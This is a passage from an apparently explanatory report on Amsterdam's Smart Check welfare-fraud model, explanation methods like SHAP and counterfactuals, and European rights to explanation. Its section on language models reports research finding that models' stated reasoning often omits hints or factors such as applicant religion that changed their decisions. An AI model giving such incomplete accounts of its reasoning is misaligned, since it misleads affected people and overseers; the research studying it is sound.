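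That doesn't show the model was fair, because the base rates come from judgments by the city's staff about people whom other staff had usually picked out. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would reproduce old biases. If staff had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' papers, the base rates would differ for that reason, and nobody could detect this by calculating from the same records.

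The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to face undeserved investigations in proportion to its size. It rejected the share of flags that are wrong because it thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. This argument is sensible, and close to what Loi and Heitz concluded about their parole judge if one averages the harm over the whole group. But it supports equalising the false positive rate just as well, and the choice between the two matters. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their papers would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

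### Reweighting the records

The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city also examined whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

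To correct the nationality bias, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose, for example, that the records cover 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and that staff judged 400 of the Western and 600 of the non-Western applications worth investigating.

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 400 records, weight 1.25 | 600 records, weight 0.83 |
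| Non-Western | 600 records, weight 0.83 | 400 records, weight 1.25 |

Each cell now counts as 500 records, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Features that stand in for nationality are therefore less useful to a model trained on these records, even though nationality itself was never an input.

In testing, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot.

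Other gaps got worse. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the difference. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

### Does fixing one gap always widen another?

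Lighthouse Reports misreads the theorem when it calls the growth of that last gap mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorem rules out bringing all of the gaps to zero, but not shrinking all of them.

The city's own figures can illustrate this. The first model wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. A hypothetical better model might find all the same cases worth investigating but wrongly flag only 80 and 65 per 1,000, respectively.

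| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 16.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.6 |

All four gaps shrink, and fewer people in both groups get a wrong flag.

Reweighting is not this kind of improvement, because it mostly moves flags from one group to another and adds no information about who has made a mistake. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants. Dropping the most doubtful flags on non-Dutch applicants would probably make the remaining ones correct even more often, which would widen the gap. The reporters described what happened in Amsterdam correctly, but an official who took their general claim seriously might stop looking for better data.

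### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city piloted Smart Check on real applications, with real consequences. It had planned to start in March, but the sources disagree about the actual dates. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register entry, from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that hosts the city's account of the project, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed on 17 April, evidently of 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in the fall of 2024. This is probably a slip, since the newsroom's technical account also gives November 2023.

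The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, that false positives had decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if by "false positives" the city meant the share of flags that were wrong, which can fall slightly while the number of wrong flags rises. The city's basis for comparison is also unclear. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each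 application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the pilot with different applications from an earlier period.

Lighthouse Reports' figures also have limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The officials couldn't exactly reproduce some of their earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

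### Why the results changed

The increase in investigations is the easier part to explain. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of people. A score from the training data means something different among ordinary applicants. If $q$ is the score, $\pi$ the base rate in training and $\pi'$ the base rate in practice, then the actual probability $q'$ satisfies

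$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

provided that the scores were calibrated in training and that the two settings differ only in their base rates. With $q = 0.56$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\pi' = 0.07$, the actual probability is about 9%. A threshold of 0.56 suits an office that thinks a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed error. In effect, the city would have been treating a missed error as ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Raising the threshold would have cut the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the wrong ones more equal.

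The change of direction is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected. The city had used it to correct for a difference between nationalities in its old investigations, and if that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the model would have flagged too many Dutch people. This doesn't obviously explain the result for women, since the city had made no correction for sex.

Staff verdicts on whether flagged applications were in order could also explain the pattern. In the pilot, the wrong flags fell mainly on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' wrong flags had. If staff were more likely to decide that these people's applications were in order, both groups would have more recorded false positives regardless of who or what flagged them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because staff verdicts were also used to test the reweighted model, and in that test the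 results were equal across nationalities.

Some of the difference between men and women may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22% more. A gap at least that large would appear roughly 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes identically. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. The city also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would look bad by chance. "Inconclusive" therefore seems a fair description of the evidence on bias. Anyone could inspect what each of the 15 features added to a score, but this did not settle which explanation was right.

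### Whether to stop

The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 claimants and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In March 2022 the council advised the city to drop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the city removed some features, including age, but continued the project. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to have agreed.

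There may have been emotion, but the council's argument about proportionality doesn't depend on it, and no bias test result could have answered that argument. The city took the council's advice on which features to use, but not on whether to build the model. Elected politicians had little say either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, after staff had been working on it for years.

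Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought Smart Check was "fundamentally a bad idea" that no technical work could fix. One of his objections was that equal treatment by nationality doesn't guarantee equal treatment of smaller groups. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20% of Dutch men and migrant women but 10% of Dutch women and migrant men. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike, so tests by gender and by nationality would both miss the problem. In November 2023 he formally advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

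Several staff members wanted to continue. De Koning would have liked another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

No pilot could have met the standard of definitely not discriminating, and the city has never held its caseworkers to that standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping was also "a decision to go back to the analog process," which the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. This comparison did not sway Van der Vliet, because her group had always said that the existing system discriminated.

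Berkers and Chen make the stronger argument about bias. The pilot gave the city no strong reason to think the model was less fair than its caseworkers, and the model had looked fairer in testing. De Zwart's point about usefulness is a much better reason to stop. A model that flags more people for investigation without being noticeably better at choosing them has failed at its purpose, even if it treats every group identically. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the city could have hired more people to talk to claimants instead.

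De Zwart also suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The national benefits office already does something similar. Since 2022 it has used a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser, and by June 2024 more than 1,800 had accepted help. But a model meant to help people protects them only if the institution keeps to that purpose. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the national auditor found serious flaws in 2025. Staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes on their conversations with parents. The office still uses the model and hasn't put it on the public register.

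### What the city has done since

Caseworkers are screening applications again, and Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate them: "Niente, zero, nada." The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

The city did plan a way to measure that bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared for the city council in 2024, Groot Wassink described a pilot that would add random checks to the usual ones, which staff make because something looks suspicious. The random checks would provide a sample of claimants whom nobody had picked out, which Smart Check's designers lacked. With enough of these checks, the city could estimate how often each group makes mistakes and how many of those mistakes its caseworkers miss. The checks wouldn't remove bias from the verdicts,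 though according to the letter, a second person reviews every decision on an application.

The city has also changed how it treats people who make mistakes. Groot Wassink wrote that it would no longer label them as fraudsters and would reduce fines further. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) now defines a breach of the duty to give information as deliberate and intended to misuse benefits. National law still obliges cities to punish some breaches, but the change helps claimants who forget to declare something, whether a caseworker or a model detects the omission.

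Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council by repealing the ordinance that had established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), and later set up a new advisory council on welfare. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new council has at most twelve seats, and claimants or representatives of their organisations must hold at least six. Like the old council, it can give unsolicited advice, and the city doesn't have to follow its advice.

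## Methods of explaining a model and how they are tested

Amsterdam's staff could read Smart Check's workings directly, but nobody can do that with a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. Its owner has to explain its output by running a second method afterwards, and researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. The two main kinds are feature attribution, which divides a score among the features, and counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

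### One refusal explained three ways

Nadia, an invented applicant, earns £20,000 a year, owes £10,000 and asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model estimates the probability that she will default. Let $m$ be the amount by which her income falls short of £40,000, and $d$ her debts, both in units of £10,000. Her score is

$$0.10 + 0.05m + 0.05d + 0.10md$$

With $m = 2$ and $d = 1$, this comes to 0.45. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.30, so it refuses Nadia.

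The most direct explanation of a model is its formula. A reader can see from the last term that debts count for more when income is low. Kentucky's points table for bail could be read the same way, and so can a short decision tree.

Readable models can be less accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared several models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features, gave a random defaulter a higher score than a random repayer 87% of the time, compared with 95% for a combination of five complicated models. Among 6,517 test applications, logistic regression rejected 570 people who repaid their loans, while the combined model rejected 40. That is a large loss of accuracy, but the loss varies from case to case. The one-page decision tree for German jobseekers did almost as well as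 the complicated model it was compared with, and Pratama and Tseng did not test a readable model like Amsterdam's.

Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret and uses feature attribution instead. It picks a reference profile, say an approved applicant who earns £40,000 and owes nothing, and runs the model on every mixture of the two people:

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | None | 0.10 |
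| £20,000 | None | 0.20 |
| £40,000 | £10,000 | 0.15 |
| £20,000 | £10,000 | 0.45 |

If the bank switches to Nadia's income first, the score rises by 0.10, and her debts then add 0.25. If it switches to her debts first, they add 0.05 and her income then adds 0.30. A feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its average contribution over every possible order:

$$\text{income: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20 \qquad \text{debts: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.15$$

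The two values add up to 0.35, the whole difference between Nadia's score and the reference. Seventeen features can be ordered in about 356 trillion ways, so SHAP, the best-known software for this, often uses a sample of those orders. LIME, the main alternative, makes many small changes to the applicant's details, runs the model on each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, rather than dividing up the score. The bank could tell Nadia that it would have lent her the money if she had owed £4,000 instead of £10,000, or if she had earned £30,000 instead of £20,000. Both statements are true, because either change alone brings her score down to exactly 0.30. Programs usually search for the smallest change, but which one is smallest depends on how change is measured. The change in debts is smaller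 in pounds (£6,000 against £10,000), while the change in income is smaller as a percentage (50% against 60%). Somebody has to choose the measure, and that choice may determine whether Nadia tries to pay off her debts or looks for a better job.

### Passing one test and failing another

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation is stable if the method gives nearly the same result when it is run again, or when it is run for a person with nearly identical data. An explanation is sparse if it mentions few features. Researchers also test simulatability, which is whether people who have the explanation can predict what the model will do.

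| What the bank tells Nadia | Faithful? | Stable? | Sparse? | Can she predict her score from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You moved house recently", sent to everyone it refuses | No, the model has no such feature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Income 0.20, debts 0.15 | Yes, for this reference profile | Yes, over all orders | Yes | Poorly |
| "We would have approved you with debts of £4,000" | Yes, for that change | If the search is fixed | Yes | Only for that change |
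| The formula | Completely | Yes | Not with dozens of features | Yes |

The Shapley values do poorly on prediction even though the bank has calculated them correctly. Nadia might conclude from them that her low income added 0.20 to her score, and that with an income of £40,000 she would score 0.25. She would actually score 0.15. The combination of low income and debts adds an extra 0.20, and the Shapley method assigns half of this to her debts, although the higher income would remove all of it.

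There are several tests of faithfulness. Suppose the bank's explanation is "low income". One test removes the named feature and checks whether the score drops. With an income of £40,000, Nadia's score falls to 0.15, so the explanation passes. Another test keeps only the named feature. With her low income but no debts, she would score 0.20 and get the loan, so low income was not enough for a refusal and the explanation fails. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests and a third common one can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A vendor who advertises a "faithful" explanation may therefore have chosen a test that the explanation passes.

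A sparse explanation, which lists only a few reasons, can omit the most useful one. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, late payments add 3 to an applicant's risk and many credit applications add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only in combination. The Shapley method gives each of these two factors 2, so a list of two reasons includes only the late payments and the credit applications. But correcting either factor in the combination would remove the full 4. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a list of the top four reasons covered only 72% of an applicant's total attribution on average.

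Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. When Pratama and Tseng changed applicants' details by about 1%, their model's estimate of default moved by nearly 8 percentage points on average. A faithful explanation of such a model may also have to change sharply in response to small changes in the input. A method that smoothed out those changes would score better on stability but hide a real fault in the model.

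Even a faithful explanation can mislead. In the same model, a previous default ranked 16th out of 17 features. The lender had already used credit history to set a loan grade, and the model relied on that grade. An applicant who got an accurate list of the model's reasons would probably never learn that an old default had counted against her.

### Disagreement between methods

Two methods often give different explanations of the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them in quite different orders. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP. Both rankings were based on averages over samples of applicants (100 for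 SHAP and 50 for LIME), so they don't show how much the methods differed on any one person.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many methods shouldn't be expected to agree because they calculate different quantities. A Shapley value measures a feature's share of the gap between a person's score and the score of a reference profile, while LIME measures how the score responds to small changes in the inputs. However, a refused applicant who gets a list of reasons is unlikely to know which quantity the bank calculated. There is also random variation within a method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME and a sampling version of SHAP give different numbers when run twice on the same person.

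The same explanation method can give different results for models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of such models using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreement was greatest between types, such as decision trees and linear models. The predictions were yes-or-no labels, so two models could agree on the label for different reasons, in which case SHAP may be describing both correctly. But a bank choosing between two such models would also be choosing which reasons its customers are given, perhaps without noticing.

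### When the explainer is the opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a customer it has refused. They argue as follows:

1. People want an explanation of a decision so that they can trust it, challenge it or do better next time. Only a true explanation helps with this.
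2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and many different explanations are equally defensible.
3. The bank produces the explanation and doesn't want a challenge, so it has a motive to choose one that gives the customer little to work with.
4. An outsider can't show that the bank chose wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to compare with.
5. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly, and would no longer need the explanation.

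They conclude that post-hoc explanations don't achieve their purpose in adversarial settings.

Nadia's case shows why the third step matters. Suppose the bank has recorded debts of £10,000 when she owes £4,000. An explanation based on her debts and one based on her income are both true of the model, but the first will probably lead her to spot the mistake, while the second gives her no reason to look.

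The experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom a bank would have. Four methods gave very different attributions for one person's prediction from one model. In a standard dataset of German borrowers with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. When the researchers switched to another type of model that reached the same decision, fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactuals still worked. In a toy example, they shifted nearly all the attribution from one feature to another by comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population. The bank could do this to Nadia by comparing her with a debt-free applicant who also earns £20,000. Her income would then get no share and her debts would get 0.25.

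These are all ordinary choices that a bank could defend, but a bank could also cheat by manipulating the explanation. Many methods run the model on unrealistic combinations of details, and the bank can change the model's output for those combinations without changing its decision about any real person.

The second step of the argument is right about complicated models, but it doesn't follow that a bank can give any reason it likes. It can't truthfully blame Nadia's postcode, and an auditor can check a counterfactual by running the model once. A regulator could also make some of the choices for the bank. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refused applicant wants to know why she fell short, which is a good reason to compare her with someone who only just qualified. They find no equally clear answer on how to divide joint effects, so the bank would still have some freedom.

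The fifth step helps an examiner more than it helps Nadia, who can't run the bank's model and may have only the explanation. The experiments used small public datasets, and they show what a bank could do but not how often banks do it.

### What language models leave out

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning could serve as an explanation without a separate method. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes to match the hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

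Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried this on 12 openly available reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would miss most of them. These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases differently raised the overall figure to 82.6%, and one model that scored 74.8% here had scored 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints.

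*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions closer to those of a bank or an employer. The study used software to propose factors that might affect loan, hiring and admissions decisions, and to create pairs of applications that differed in one factor. In 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. In pairs where the decision differed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other.

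Arcuschin and colleagues looked for factors that models rarely cite, and discarded any that the models cited in more than 30% of the flipped cases. Their results therefore show that such omissions happen, but not how common they are. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' race and sex far more openly than the others.

Omissions may be more common when a model works from files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models questions on matters of opinion, along with evidence of the user's views. When the models adapted their answers to those views, all 15 were less likely to write that they were doing so if the evidence came from a retrieved document instead of the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The same was true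 if the model had to infer the user's views from sources such as emails or browsing history. Nobody knows whether this carries over to benefit claims, but a model in a welfare office would get much of its information from documents.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out, so written reasoning that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They ran other tests on cases that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the cases passed one of these other tests. Repeated attempts also made models more likely to mention some hints at least once. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of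 the time, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata.

*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases the reasoning throughout, so that its effect builds up without any sentence mentioning it. The stated reasoning would then produce the answer but omit the hint that influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this differs from inventing a story. But if a loan applicant's religion had influenced the decision in this way, she would object to its omission from the explanation even if every other sentence were accurate.

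### Where explanations help

Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging and scientific research, where everyone involved has the same goal. If an attribution suggests that a model relies on something irrelevant, an engineer can test that on the model itself. She therefore doesn't need the one true explanation, and having several gives her more possibilities to test.

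Pratama and Tseng used attributions in this way to catch an error in a paragraph that a small language model wrote to explain the attributions for a refused applicant. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The paragraph listed age, income and the venture as reasons for the high risk, although all three lowered it according to the attributions. It also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. This is one case with a weak model, and the attributions were an average of two methods that often give different results. Still, a program could have caught the mismatch by comparing the paragraph with the attributions, and Pratama and Tseng recommend such a check before any explanation is sent.

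Readable models avoid some of these problems because nobody has to approximate them. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a way to keep this advantage when a benefits office uses a language model. The language model would extract facts such as income and residency from a claimant's documents, and a network of explicit probabilities, specified in advance by experts, would be used to reason from those facts. The claimant could then challenge a particular link in the network. This is only a design so far, and Leonelli considers extracting the facts its most uncertain step.

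Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings. A readable model can still leave a choice between explanations. Nadia's formula fits on one line but allows two counterfactuals. If the bank gives her the formula and the figures it used, she can work out both herself, so the bank doesn't have to choose one for her. She can also check whether it has her debts right. But the formula doesn't show why the bank set the threshold at 0.30.

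## The explanation an institution owes to the people it decides about

Nadia's bank might have set its threshold at 0.30 because it loses money on riskier loans. An engineer could confirm that the formula is faithful without learning this reason. The reason is part of a justification, which explains why a decision is acceptable, as distinct from what caused it. People who get a bad decision may want both a justification and an account of the causes, and most also want to know what they can do about it.

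### Three questions about one refusal

Ruth's office refuses her request for an advance and sends her a letter explaining exactly what happened. Her score started at 0.02. Moving house in the last three months added 0.07 and paying rent in cash added 0.05, bringing it to 0.14. The office asks everyone who scores above 0.10 for a tenancy agreement. Ruth rents a room from a woman who never wrote one, so the caseworker turned her down.

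The letter fully explains how the model produced its output, and Ruth could recalculate her score from it. But it doesn't explain why the office uses a model that counts moving house against someone who moved because she had lost her job, or a rule that accepts only a tenancy agreement as proof.

Ruth also can't tell from the letter whether a note from her landlady would help, who could overrule the caseworker, or whether an appeal would finish before her rent is due. She needs to know these things to contest the decision, which means challenging it before someone with the power to change it.

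An office can answer any of the three questions without answering the others. If a caseworker phoned Ruth and said the office would pay her once she sent a note from the landlady, she would know what to do without learning that there was a model. If the office published a study showing that its checks save more than they cost, she would have part of a justification but would still not know her score.

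### Describing a rule and justifying it

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, separates two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if people can't work out its rule, and nonintuitive if they know the rule but can't see why it makes sense. Post-hoc explanations and readable models deal with the first complaint. But Selbst and Barocas argue that people often ask for an explanation to judge whether the rule is a good basis for a decision, and a description of the rule isn't enough for that.

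A model learns correlations without reasons, so readers have to supply the reasons. Someone who reads Ruth's letter may suppose that people who commit fraud move often to avoid being found. That could be right, or investigators may find more discrepancies in the files of people whose addresses keep changing. A plausible story can make a bad rule look sensible, and a feature that nobody can explain may still predict fraud well. Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document how they built a model and why, including the choice of target variable. An office would write this document itself and would probably present itself favorably, but a critic could at least check its claims.

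In a 2020 paper on hidden assumptions, Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined explanations that pick out a few features, which include both counterfactuals and the reasons that American lenders give for refusing credit. Nadia's bank told her that it would have approved her with debts of £4,000 or an income of £30,000. This is useful advice only under several assumptions:

- **A change in a feature corresponds to something she can do.** Nadia can't simply earn more. She might have to change jobs, and a model that also counted time in the current job would then raise her score.
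- **The bank can tell which change is easier.** Data on other applicants show how much incomes and debts vary, but not how hard it would be for Nadia to change hers.
- **The change affects nothing else in her life.** A second job might cost her more in childcare than it pays.
- **The model stays the same.** If the bank lowers its threshold to 0.25 while she is paying off her debts, she will still score 0.30 when she gets down to £4,000, and the bank will refuse her again.

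A bank could give Nadia better advice if it knew more about her circumstances, but she may not want it to know them. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since the explanation was supposed to respect her autonomy. The last assumption is easier to deal with, because the bank could promise to honour its advice for a year. That commitment would probably be worth more to Nadia than a statement about the model.

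### A right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions owe people explanations because of an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to represent one's own interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, because institutions such as employers and welfare offices control much of what they need.
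2. Before a decision, they have to know the rules in order to act on them. Afterwards, they have to know how the office applied the rules in order to spot mistakes and hold someone responsible.
3. They usually can't find this out unless the institution explains it.
4. Explaining usually costs the institution little compared with what people lose without it.

On this view, the office owes Ruth an explanation of how its rules led it to refuse her and why it thinks those rules are justified. Without the second part, she could complain only that the office misapplied its rules, not that the rules were bad.

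Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. The weak point in Vredenburgh's argument may be the third step. A charity or an ombudsman with access to the model could find the mistakes for Ruth, and might find more than she would. Explanations also help people with time and education more than people without them. But an ombudsman who reviews the model won't know that Ruth has a landlady who would vouch for her. Some relevant facts are known only to the claimant, and she can't tell which to mention unless someone tells her what the decision depended on.

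Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) think that some explanations have to go beyond the model and the institution. Their example in *Beyond Model Interpretability* is the American hospital software that gave black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. The model's features explain a low score by low predicted costs. Explaining why equally ill black patients cost less requires describing a social structure in which they find it harder to get care. No attribution method can produce this explanation, because the structure isn't one of the model's inputs.

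An explanation based on social structure can change what people think should be done, as it did for the hospital software. It is less clear that a hospital owes one to each patient, because it explains a pattern across many people, may not fit the particular case, and isn't something a patient can do much with. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing an explanation according to who needs it, and distinguishes a system's developers, the staff who use it, its auditors and the people it affects. A structural explanation seems most useful to auditors and to whoever can change the rule.

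### Do officials explain themselves any better?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparency often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. The reasons a caseworker or recruiter gives may not be the real ones, and juries give no reasons.

This is a good objection to demanding a complete account of a model's workings, but an institution can give reasons for a decision without one. A judge's written reasons commit the court to a view of the facts and the law, and a higher court can overturn the decision if that view is wrong. Nobody expects those reasons to describe how the judge's brain works. An office could give the same kind of reasons for a decision that involved a model. Without examining the model, it could tell Ruth which regulation requires proof of address, what it accepted as proof, and why hers fell short.

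Reasons of this kind can be legally correct and still mislead. Suppose the office's letter said only that Ruth had no tenancy agreement. This would be true, and the regulations might permit a refusal on that ground. But the office never asks claimants with scores below 0.10 for an agreement, so many people without one still get their money. The office refused Ruth partly because of her score, and a letter that doesn't mention it omits the part of the decision she has most reason to dispute. An office can often give proper reasons without revealing how its model works, but it has to disclose that the model affected the decision.

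### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling in the case, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

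The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Under the new ruling, as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, to provide meaningful information a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data.

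The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model. The court also held that handing over an algorithm would not be a sufficiently intelligible explanation, and that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which relies on the assumptions that Barocas and colleagues describe. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must give that information to an authority or court, which balances the interests involved.

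This ruling thoroughly covers how a score was produced, and it treats the explanation as a way for people to contest the decision. It doesn't oblige a company to defend its choice of model. It also leaves a difficulty for offices like Ruth's, where a caseworker makes the final decision. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so lawyers could argue at length about whether the caseworker drew strongly on the score.

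Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, even if a human made the decision. The system must be on a list that includes uses in employment, education and essential services, and the decision must seriously affect the person asking for the explanation. The institution has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

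It is doubtful that anyone can use this right yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but under an amendment the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to be in force. But a person who invoked it today would probably be told that no listed system is legally high-risk yet.

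### Reasons for refusing credit

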